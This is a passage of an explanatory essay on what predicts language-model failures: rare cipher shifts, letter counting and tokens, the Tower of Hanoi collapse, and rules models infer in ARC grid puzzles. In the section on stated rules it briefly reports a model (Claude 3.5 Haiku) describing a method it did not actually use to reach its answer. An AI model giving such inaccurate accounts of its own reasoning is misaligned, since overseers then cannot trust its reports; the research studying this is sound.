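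| Decode a shift of 3, or of 2 | 76 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of some words, or the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80 | 32 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |

(Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 turns Celsius into Fahrenheit.)

On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent with the three common shifts and below 3 percent with each of the other 22. It got 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but below 3 percent with a shift of 2. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, even though rot-13 is the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4's training text differs from the public collection in which they counted the shifts.

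Two checks count against the possibility that the rare versions are just harder in some way nobody noticed. The first is sorting. Text mentions descending order for numbers about as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (80 and 82 percent). Its accuracy did differ by direction for words, where alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse. The second check uses rot-13, in which encoding and decoding are the same operation because 13 is half of 26. With likely English sentences, GPT-4 still got 51 percent right when the result was English and 21 percent when the result was gibberish.

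When the researchers replaced one word of a sentence with a similar but unlikely one, GPT-4 tended to change it back. A bridge "of their owl" became "of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, one of its answers was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because a decoder that learns almost nothing from the code must rely on the probability of the text.

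An ordinary test would probably have missed the effect. Someone checking whether GPT-4 can read rot-13 would encode normal sentences and find that it often can. They would not think to try nonsense, because people don't expect decoding a cipher to depend on how plausible the message is.

The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 put text into rot-13, its accuracy was 21 percent for likely sentences and 11 percent for unlikely ones, but input probability made no difference when it reversed sentences or wrote Pig Latin. It mattered a great deal for the birthdays of public figures, where GPT-4 got 99 percent right for the most mentioned people and 23 percent for the least mentioned. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so for the model to know it, the fact must have been in its training data.

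A further prediction, that models would struggle with tasks for which people use their bodies, was less clearly confirmed. GPT-4 got no sentences right in the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. When given a list of the replacements for every letter, so that it needed no keyboard, it still got only 12 percent entirely right. The list did cut the typical number of wrong letters per sentence from 18 to 4, so the lack of a keyboard was part of the problem. Much of the remaining difficulty may come from having to output gibberish. A known difference between people and models can therefore correctly predict a failure without being its main cause.

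### What reasoning models changed

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a journal version of the study, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same pattern. The models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, were all built before reasoning models became common. A chain of thought should help with ciphers because it lets a model decode one letter at a time.

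Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 decode shift ciphers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4 was nearly perfect when it could treat the letters as numbers, so it could do the reasoning that the cipher requires. With letters, its accuracy fell as the shift grew, as expected if each step carries some risk of error. But accuracy rose sharply at a shift of 13 (rot-13), and it was higher for likely answers. GPT-4 apparently combined working through the steps, remembering rot-13 and favouring plausible words.

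OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first real test of whether training for reasoning would remove the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. The rare versions were no longer a problem. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters. GPT-4 had scored 3 percent on the second-letter version. The probability of the answer still mattered. The model decoded 92 percent of the messages in the most likely group and 47 percent in the least likely.

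The researchers also made some tasks harder, because a test on which a model gets everything right can't show which version of a task it does better on. When all the words in a list started with *i*, o1 sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With cipher shifts of 13 and 12, it did about equally well on likely sentences, but it did better with 13 on less likely ones. o1 also wrote more tokens before giving unlikely answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied how likely the answer was. It wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. For three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, the token counts hardly differed.

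The pull toward English words is sometimes visible in a model's answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) records OpenAI's GPT-4o decoding "udnler coptzh", two made-up words encoded with a shift of 3. GPT-4o explained the method correctly and then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but GPT-4o gave the English word "ranker" where the first should be "rakibo".

### Rare programming languages in 2026

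For the models of 2026, the best evidence on rare tasks comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 ordinary programming problems in languages that hardly anyone uses, such as Brainfuck, whose eight commands move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. GitHub lists about 340 times as many Python projects as Brainfuck projects, and for the rarest language the ratio is above 60,000. The top models solved every problem in Python, but no model scored above 11.2 percent in the rare languages, even with the documentation provided.

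This gap is much bigger than o1's, but it's weaker evidence about frequency. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, whereas the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a human programmer would also much prefer Python. Sharma and Chopra give the strange design as the more important reason for the difficulty.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on four of the languages. The models could edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4, which had solved at most 6.2 percent of the Brainfuck problems in the earlier tests, now solved 98.8 percent. Across the four languages it averaged 99.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent.

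Opus and GPT-5.4 often solved the problems by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then testing and repairing the Python. They did this unprompted. When the researchers forbade it, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. So the strongest models seem to get around the weakness by turning a rare task into a common one, which is sensible if unlikely text is what gives them trouble. Weaker models did not manage it. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7 percent, although all six models in the study had scored within seven points of each other on a standard test with Python projects.

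When the best models have tools and time, the effect is now little help in predicting whether they will finish a task, but it still helps predict how they will approach it and on which tasks they will outperform cheaper models.

### Why letters are hard to count

Until recently, chatbots were notorious for miscounting the *r*'s in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the model never received the word as a sequence of letters. Before training, developers run a program that collects frequent strings of characters into a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A model might then receive "strawberry" as three numbers, one each for the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", though the split differs from model to model.

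Anyone who knew this could have predicted trouble with spelling without having an opinion on whether models can reason. The nearest human equivalent is counting the letters in a word one has only heard, which is possible but requires knowing the spelling and going through it.

Models know how to spell at least common words. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99 percent right. The models must have learned the spellings from text, since the tokens don't reveal them. Smaller models learn spelling less well. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models of about 7 billion parameters because those of about 3 billion could not spell out tokens accurately enough.

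Training and input give opposite predictions for nonsense words. Models should find it easier to count the letters of an English word than those of a random string if familiarity matters, but harder if tokens matter, because a random string contains few frequent chunks and so is cut into smaller pieces. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of matching lengths. The words had about 3.2 characters per token and the random strings about 1.9. Across five tasks with letters and one with long texts, most comparisons showed no clear difference, but random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did.

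When asked for the length of an English word without reasoning first, the models were right for 97.7 percent of one-token words and 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens. One of them, Gemma 4, received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and gave its length as 11 letters instead of 10. Words with many tokens also tend to be long, so part of the drop in accuracy probably has nothing to do with tokens, and the comparison with random strings is better evidence of their effect.

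Some evidence points the other way. *CharBench* (2025) tested how well models count the occurrences of a letter, and found that their accuracy depended more on the number of occurrences than on how the word was split into tokens. People's accuracy would also depend on the number of occurrences.

Tokens also can't fully explain a miscount if the model has the answer and then loses it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say in a single forward pass whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times. The models did little better than guessing, and several nearly always answered "1". Yet their early and middle layers held information about the right count that a simple classifier could read. By swapping activity between prompts, the researchers traced the failure to a few components in the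 last layers, which lowered the score of the right answer in favour of likelier ones. This resembles the way memorised sums interfered with a working method for addition. It also suggests that a bias towards likely answers contributes to the mistakes that people blame on tokens.

### How current models count

The reliable way to count a word's letters is to write them out separately, so that each becomes its own token, and then count them. Reasoning models do this in their chain of thought. In a sample from *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model counts the *r*s in the misspelled word "strawberrry". It lists eleven letters, finds *r* in positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly concludes that there are four. It then wavers over this answer because the user may have meant the more familiar "strawberry", which it wrongly counts as having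 two.

With reasoning switched on, the models that Larni and colleagues tested gave the right length for every one-token word and for 75 percent of those with six or more tokens. But Qwen3.6 got worse at recognising palindromes when it reasoned after seeing examples. No model could reliably copy the text between two given character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best score was 6.75 percent. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

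By late 2025, the leading models had learned to answer the strawberry question but still got some similar questions wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made mistakes on slight variations, such as "strawberry" with an extra *r*. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models made such mistakes, and all three companies have since released stronger models. A model that can run code can avoid these mistakes by counting the letters with a one-line program.

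### Are people any different?

People process probable sentences more easily too, and many readers take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle. People also reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same. McCoy and colleagues think people decoding the sentence about the bridge might well write "own" for "owl".

McCoy and colleagues nevertheless expect people to be much less affected, because a person can apply one rule to every shift and ignore how odd the message sounds. That is plausible, as it's hard to imagine someone who can count back three letters but not two. But they didn't test any people, and some people who know what an even number is still call 798 odd, which is a reason not to be too confident.

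The objection is weaker than it seems, because the predictions were based on what the models had been doing in training, not on a fact about people. The comparison with people explains why the results were surprising, since most of us would judge the difficulty of a shift of 2 by how hard it would be for us.

### Low scores that did not last

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 2 percent on a shift of 2. About a year later, the o1 results showed that language models can follow a rule, so GPT-4's low score was not proof that they can't. The o1 results are still consistent with the prediction by McCoy and colleagues, which was only that some cases would be harder than others.

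A cautious claim that something is "harder" is difficult to disprove. When o1 got nearly everything right, the researchers made the tasks more difficult until a gap reappeared, and anyone could do the same with every new model. Still, the predictions could have failed, for example if GPT-4 had sorted words equally well in both directions, as it did with numbers. A more serious worry is that a real gap can stop mattering, since few users will ever need a list of words starting with *i* in reverse alphabetical order.

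Developers can also train away a known weakness. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents signs that they did this with the strawberry question. Such a fix fits the theory well because it makes one rare question common and leaves similar questions as they were. The improvement in o1 was broader. It extended to second-letter acronyms, which a company is unlikely to train on, so o1 had presumably learned something more general about working through steps.

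McCoy and colleagues reply that a prediction must account for everything a system was optimised for. They note that o1's training rewarded reasoning and probably also included a great deal of next-word prediction, and they say its behaviour reflects both. That seems right, but it makes the method harder to use. In 2023 one sentence could describe what the models had learned to do. Companies now add long rounds of reinforcement learning and publish little about them, and anyone free to guess at the training can explain almost any result afterwards.

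Predictions from the input format have held up better in this respect. If a model's tokenizer is public, anyone can look up how it splits "undeclared" and expect errors before asking the question. Developers could also remove this cause of error. Some experimental models, such as ByT5, do not divide text into tokens of this kind and handle spelling better, but most of the models people use still do.

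## The Tower of Hanoi: limits on long chains of steps

The predictions about ciphers and letter counting started from what models read in training and how they receive text. Predictions can also start from the architecture, particularly the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. Computer scientists have proved theorems about the limits this sets, and in 2025 an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, seemed to show such a limit in practice.

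### What one forward pass cannot do

Suppose someone reads out a list of swaps for five cups in a row (first and third, second and fifth, and so on) and asks for the final order. Doing 1,000 swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A team could finish in ten rounds by merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on. Each doubling of the list adds another round, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is.

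Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise with threshold circuits, an idealised kind of hardware unrelated to the circuits that researchers find inside trained networks. Each gate checks whether at least (or at most) a set number of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length *n* and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that in a single forward pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

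TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying long numbers. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class where the depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*, as the rounds of merging do. L allows a computer working memory that grows with the logarithm of *n*, and P allows it time that grows as a fixed power of *n*. Each class contains the ones before it. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the others, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, or systems of linear equations of every size, in one pass.

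### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap to an order already in the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves more generally that a transformer that writes *t* tokens before answering can carry out *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

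| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most L |
| About *n* | The cup problem, and every other task that needs only a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly P |

Neither theorem is much use for predicting how a particular chatbot will do. The limit on a single pass applies to exact answers on long enough inputs. Twenty rounds of merging are enough for a million swaps, so a model with dozens of layers might in principle handle any list a user would type. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their proof doesn't cover models that read their own output, as chatbots do with every token. The positive result uses a slightly idealised transformer, and it shows that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them. A chain of thought can give a model enough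 steps, but the model still has to get each one right.

### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest of *n* disks can't move until the other *n* − 1 are on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to end up on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

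M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

The solution is long but simple. The player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, starting with the first, and always in the same direction round the pegs. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. A player who knows this never has to plan ahead, but does have to keep track of the disks.

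### Where accuracy collapsed

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Apple researchers wanted a task they could make harder without changing its rules. They used three other puzzles as well: swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river. A program checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

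Claude solved the five-disk tower almost every time. Its accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to near zero beyond that. The models wrote more reasoning as the towers grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though they were mostly well below their 64,000-token limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

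Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the solution rather than finding it. Critics replied that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi procedure, so supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the same thing happened with the less familiar checkers puzzle. But the procedure they supplied for checkers is a search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which moves to make, so that result is weak evidence about following instructions.

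### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One complaint was that long solutions run into output limits. Some models stopped with remarks such as "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

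At about ten tokens per move, however, a list of moves for twelve disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes earlier than this and suggests that models stop too soon because they misjudge how much room they have. That can't explain most of the failures. Stopping too soon would leave the list incomplete, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested only the Tower of Hanoi, found no cut-off answers.

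Lawsen was right about the river crossings. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat for three, yet the models got a zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version of their paper. They noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, where the puzzle has an 11-move solution, and made their first mistake as early as the fourth move.

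Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software to do integrals in an exam meant to test understanding. They have a point, since the program is in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory. But a model that can write the program has the solution in some form, which makes it harder to blame the collapse on ignorance of how the puzzle works.

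### How small errors add up

As with carries in long sums, a model that gets each move right with probability *p* completes a tower of *n* disks with probability *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, if its mistakes are independent. At 99.9 percent per move, it finishes ten disks about 36 percent of the time, and at 99.99 percent, about 90 percent of the time. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so 90 percent becomes 81, then 66, 43, 18 and 3. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks will show a steep drop even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

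The formula above predicts a sharp collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi for any system that follows the algorithm with occasional slips. This undermines the common reading of such a collapse as a sign of pattern matching. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy often fell abruptly. They argue that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching because a system that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, even though they give the same formula for the Tower of Hanoi.

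The formula is still too simple because it treats errors as independent, an assumption that fits the data badly according to *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026). The paper proposes that attention is always slightly off, that these deviations add up as the text grows, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, the accuracy for a task of length *c* is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve lies between −K/*c* and K/*c*, where K measures how precise the model is.

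*Lost in Context* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy for different numbers of disks, so the two formulas can be compared. Each formula has one adjustable number, set in the table to match the score for eight disks. The length *c* is the number of moves, and the last three columns are percentages.

| Disks | Moves | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
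| 5 | 31 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| 6 | 63 | 96 | 86 | 100 |
| 7 | 127 | 82 | 74 | 87 |
| 8 | 255 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16 | 9 | 15 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Accumulating errors give the better match, though this comparison covers only one model and one puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It mostly fitted well but failed completely in one case. They propose it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The collapse also depends on the test. In *Lost in Context*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model the Apple researchers used, still solved 41 percent of the eight-disk puzzles.

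### A million moves without a mistake

If errors build up with the length of the text, a model should do better when given only one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this with twenty disks and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for reasoning. They started a new conversation for each move, with the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and a program passed these to the next conversation.

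They found that the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. It was around one in a thousand for replies of normal length, which would still make a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. They therefore asked for several replies at each step and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability *p* and the wrong ones all agree, the right reply wins with probability

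1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³)

For *p* = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the whole run has a 99.9 percent chance of success. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not quite true, because a few steps were unusually error-prone and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

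Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and split up the task themselves, so their result is evidence about carrying out a strategy, not finding one. The program also did part of the work by remembering the position, as a board does for a human player.

### How far do people get?

Psychologists test planning with very small versions of the Tower of Hanoi. *Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum* describes a test in which adults moved three wooden disks and, if they succeeded, four. *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors* used five disks with a five-minute limit. The reasoning models of 2025 were nearly perfect at these sizes, so such tests give no evidence that people do better on the larger towers where the models failed.

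People in these experiments also have the disks in front of them. The models in the Apple study had to list every move without a board, which is more like dictating the 1,023 moves for ten disks with one's eyes shut. Few people could keep track of the disks for that long. With pen and paper, a patient person could draw the position after every move and continue for as long as their concentration lasted. At one move per second, ten disks would take 17 minutes and twenty would take 12 days. Nobody knows how many mistakes people would make, but the mistakes would add up in the same way.

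The missing board is an auxiliary factor if the test is meant to measure planning, but not if it is meant to measure how long a system can work without a mistake, because keeping track of the position is then part of the ability being tested. Outside puzzles, this kind of reliability limits the length of the jobs a model can finish unaided, which the evaluator METR measures as a "time horizon".

### The cost of thinking

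The drop in reasoning near the point of collapse looked especially damning because one would expect a thinker to work harder on harder problems. Reasoning models generally do work harder on them. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same set of problems, which covered seven types. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how they timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Both people and models spent the least effort on simple arithmetic and the most on puzzles with coloured grids.

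*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between the number of tokens it generated and human response times was 0.57 among problems of the same kind and 0.97 across kinds. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on few kinds of problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that de Varda's team found the same pattern in five more models.

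Critics objected that models write long answers out of habit, even for 2 + 2, and that similar effort doesn't imply similar mechanisms. Hu and Wang tested the first objection by comparing easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without a carry. Two OpenAI models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain as habit. The objection about mechanisms stands, because almost any step-by-step method will take longer on a problem with more steps. De Varda's team accepts that the correlation doesn't show that people and models use the same procedure.

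People and models also differ in when they keep working on a problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data and compared attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, apparently in part because some people gave up early. But models that failed a puzzle tended to write more than those that solved it. The pattern was less clear for a third set of problems, about relations between things. Still, if people also give up when a problem looks hopeless, then writing less about a ten-disk tower is poor evidence that a model wasn't reasoning about the smaller ones.

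### What caused the collapse

The theorem about a single forward pass doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, because the models wrote their moves one after another and so had thousands of passes. They didn't need the earlier moves to work out which disk comes next, because the number of the move determines it. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the twelfth move uses the third-smallest disk. A shallow circuit can work that out. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the architecture does contribute to the failures, because attention becomes less exact as the text grows. This makes errors more likely but doesn't make a correct solution impossible, and better training or shorter contexts can reduce the effect.

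Test design explains all the failures on the impossible river crossings and any towers that models abandoned to save space. The all-or-nothing scoring also made a small error rate look like a total loss of ability. Most of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi itself seems to come from errors on individual steps, since it disappeared when Meyerson and colleagues kept each step short and corrected the errors, even though they used a weaker model.

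The river crossing with three pairs needs another explanation, because eleven moves are too few for small slips to matter much, and the models often went wrong by the fourth. Unlike the tower, this puzzle has no simple rule for the next move, so the solver has to search and check the constraints. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of it are also scarcer on the web. That would fit GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers, but they didn't test this explanation, for example by varying the puzzle's familiarity while keeping its difficulty the same.

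## Grid puzzles: right answers from unintended rules

The Tower of Hanoi has rules the solver knows in advance, but in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples. Several rules can fit the same examples, so a right answer doesn't reveal which one the solver used.

The AI researcher François Chollet released ARC, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct. Chollet made 1,000 of these puzzles and kept 200 private.

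The aim was to measure how efficiently a person or machine picks up a new skill, not how much it already knows. The puzzles therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea that the world consists of objects that persist and move, a sense of small numbers and of "largest" and "smallest", and simple spatial ideas such as lines, symmetry and containment. Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that psychologists disagree about whether people are born with these ideas, but everyone ends up with them. Chollet argued that a test built on them would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems.

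### One puzzle, two rules

Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on up to 9 for brown. In this made-up puzzle, each starting grid is a single row and each answer is a single cell.

| | Row | As numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, green, cyan | 1 3 8 | green (3) |
| Example 2 | yellow, yellow, magenta, yellow, yellow | 4 4 6 4 4 | magenta (6) |
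| Test | red, grey, orange | 2 5 7 | ? |

Most people would pick the colour in the middle, grey. For a very similar puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule, which was to find the numbers that occur least often. If there was only one, that was the answer, and if there were several, the answer was the second smallest.

This rule works for both examples. In the first, every number occurs once, and the second smallest of 1, 3 and 8 is 3. In the second, 6 is the only number that occurs just once. For the test row, the second smallest of 2, 5 and 7 is 5, which is grey again. If red and grey trade places, the row becomes 5 2 7. The middle colour is now red, but Claude's rule still gives grey.

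### How often the rule was the intended one

Claude's rule comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a 2025 study by Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell. The team used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC with 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 ideas such as "above and below" or "same and different". They tested three 2025 reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one try per grid and had to state its rule along with its answer.

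The models were given the puzzles as either numbers or images, with or without the ability to write and run Python programs. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images and built their answers in an editor. The table shows the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
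|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

At low effort, o3 scored about nine points lower with numbers and about the same with images. Python helped o3 with images because o3 could use it to run image-analysis software. Formatting errors partly explain Claude's low score, which rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent when the researchers also accepted correct grids with, for example, extra brackets.

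On these figures, o3 does slightly better than people when it is given the grids as numbers. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. The next table covers only correct grids. The models were given the grids as numbers and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
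|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Mitchell puts the share of intended rules at about 70 percent for the models and 90 percent for people. The figure for people leaves out the rules that nobody could classify; of the rest, 91.1 percent were intended. If every unclear rule had been unintended, people would have been level with o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but it makes the gap less certain than it appears from the round numbers.

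The ranking reverses when the rules are counted as well as the grids, if the rules are taken at face value. o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule for about 55 percent of the puzzles. People did so for about 67 percent, assuming their unclear rules matched the intended ones as often as their clear rules did.

With images, the models were better at finding rules than at producing grids. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but got 29.2 percent of the grids right, and for Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. If the test is about abstraction, these errors are auxiliary factors, so grid accuracy on images understates the models' ability to abstract.

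### Can a stated rule show how a model works?

All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule described the accompanying grid more than 90 percent of the time. For correct grids this is weak evidence, because a model can state a rule that gives its answer without having used that rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it said it had reached 95 by carrying the 1.

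Incorrect grids are more informative, because a rule invented afterwards to sound sensible would be unlikely to produce the exact mistake in the grid. Yet the rules matched the incorrect grids too. The answer format also put the rule before the grid, so a model could refer to its rule while filling in the cells. Both the rule and the grid may instead reflect a decision already made in the chain of thought that preceded them, but the rule would still be a fair description of that decision.

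A stated rule is also evidence about only one attempt. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the grids. The overall share of rules in each category hardly changed, but a model's rules for a given grid fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. So we can say that o3 often produces an unintended rule for a certain puzzle, but not that it has a fixed one.

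### Two readings of an unintended rule

Mitchell concludes that accuracy overstates how far the models have the human-like abstraction that ARC is supposed to measure. Someone who removes the top and bottom objects from a grid can do the same with objects of any size, colour or shape, whereas a rule about colour numbers works only while the numbers happen to fit the pattern. Mitchell adds that to predict how a system will behave in new situations, people need to know how its understanding matches their own. Beger and colleagues similarly argue that working together depends on shared ideas, because people can't follow an explanation without them. They accept that an unfamiliar method can be an advantage elsewhere, for example in finding new patterns in protein data.

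Millière and Rathkopf's general case against mechanistic chauvinism leads to a different reading. The examples are all the evidence a solver has, so if two rules fit them equally well, a person's preference for one doesn't make it correct. Beger and colleagues partly agree, and say they don't consider the unintended rules incorrect.

The models were also given numbers where people saw colours. Numbers, unlike colours, have an order, so someone who gets "2 5 7" has good reason to notice which number is largest. People might well use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to human-like abstraction, which fails whatever people would do with numbers. This is a good defence of their main conclusion, but it doesn't support the further claim that the models are worse at abstraction than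 people, because the two groups would need to see the same thing for that comparison.

One problem is that "unintended" covers very different rules. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. This is close to what "outside" means, the region one can reach from the edge without crossing a wall, though Beger and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the idea of containment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, also lists connectedness as core knowledge in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

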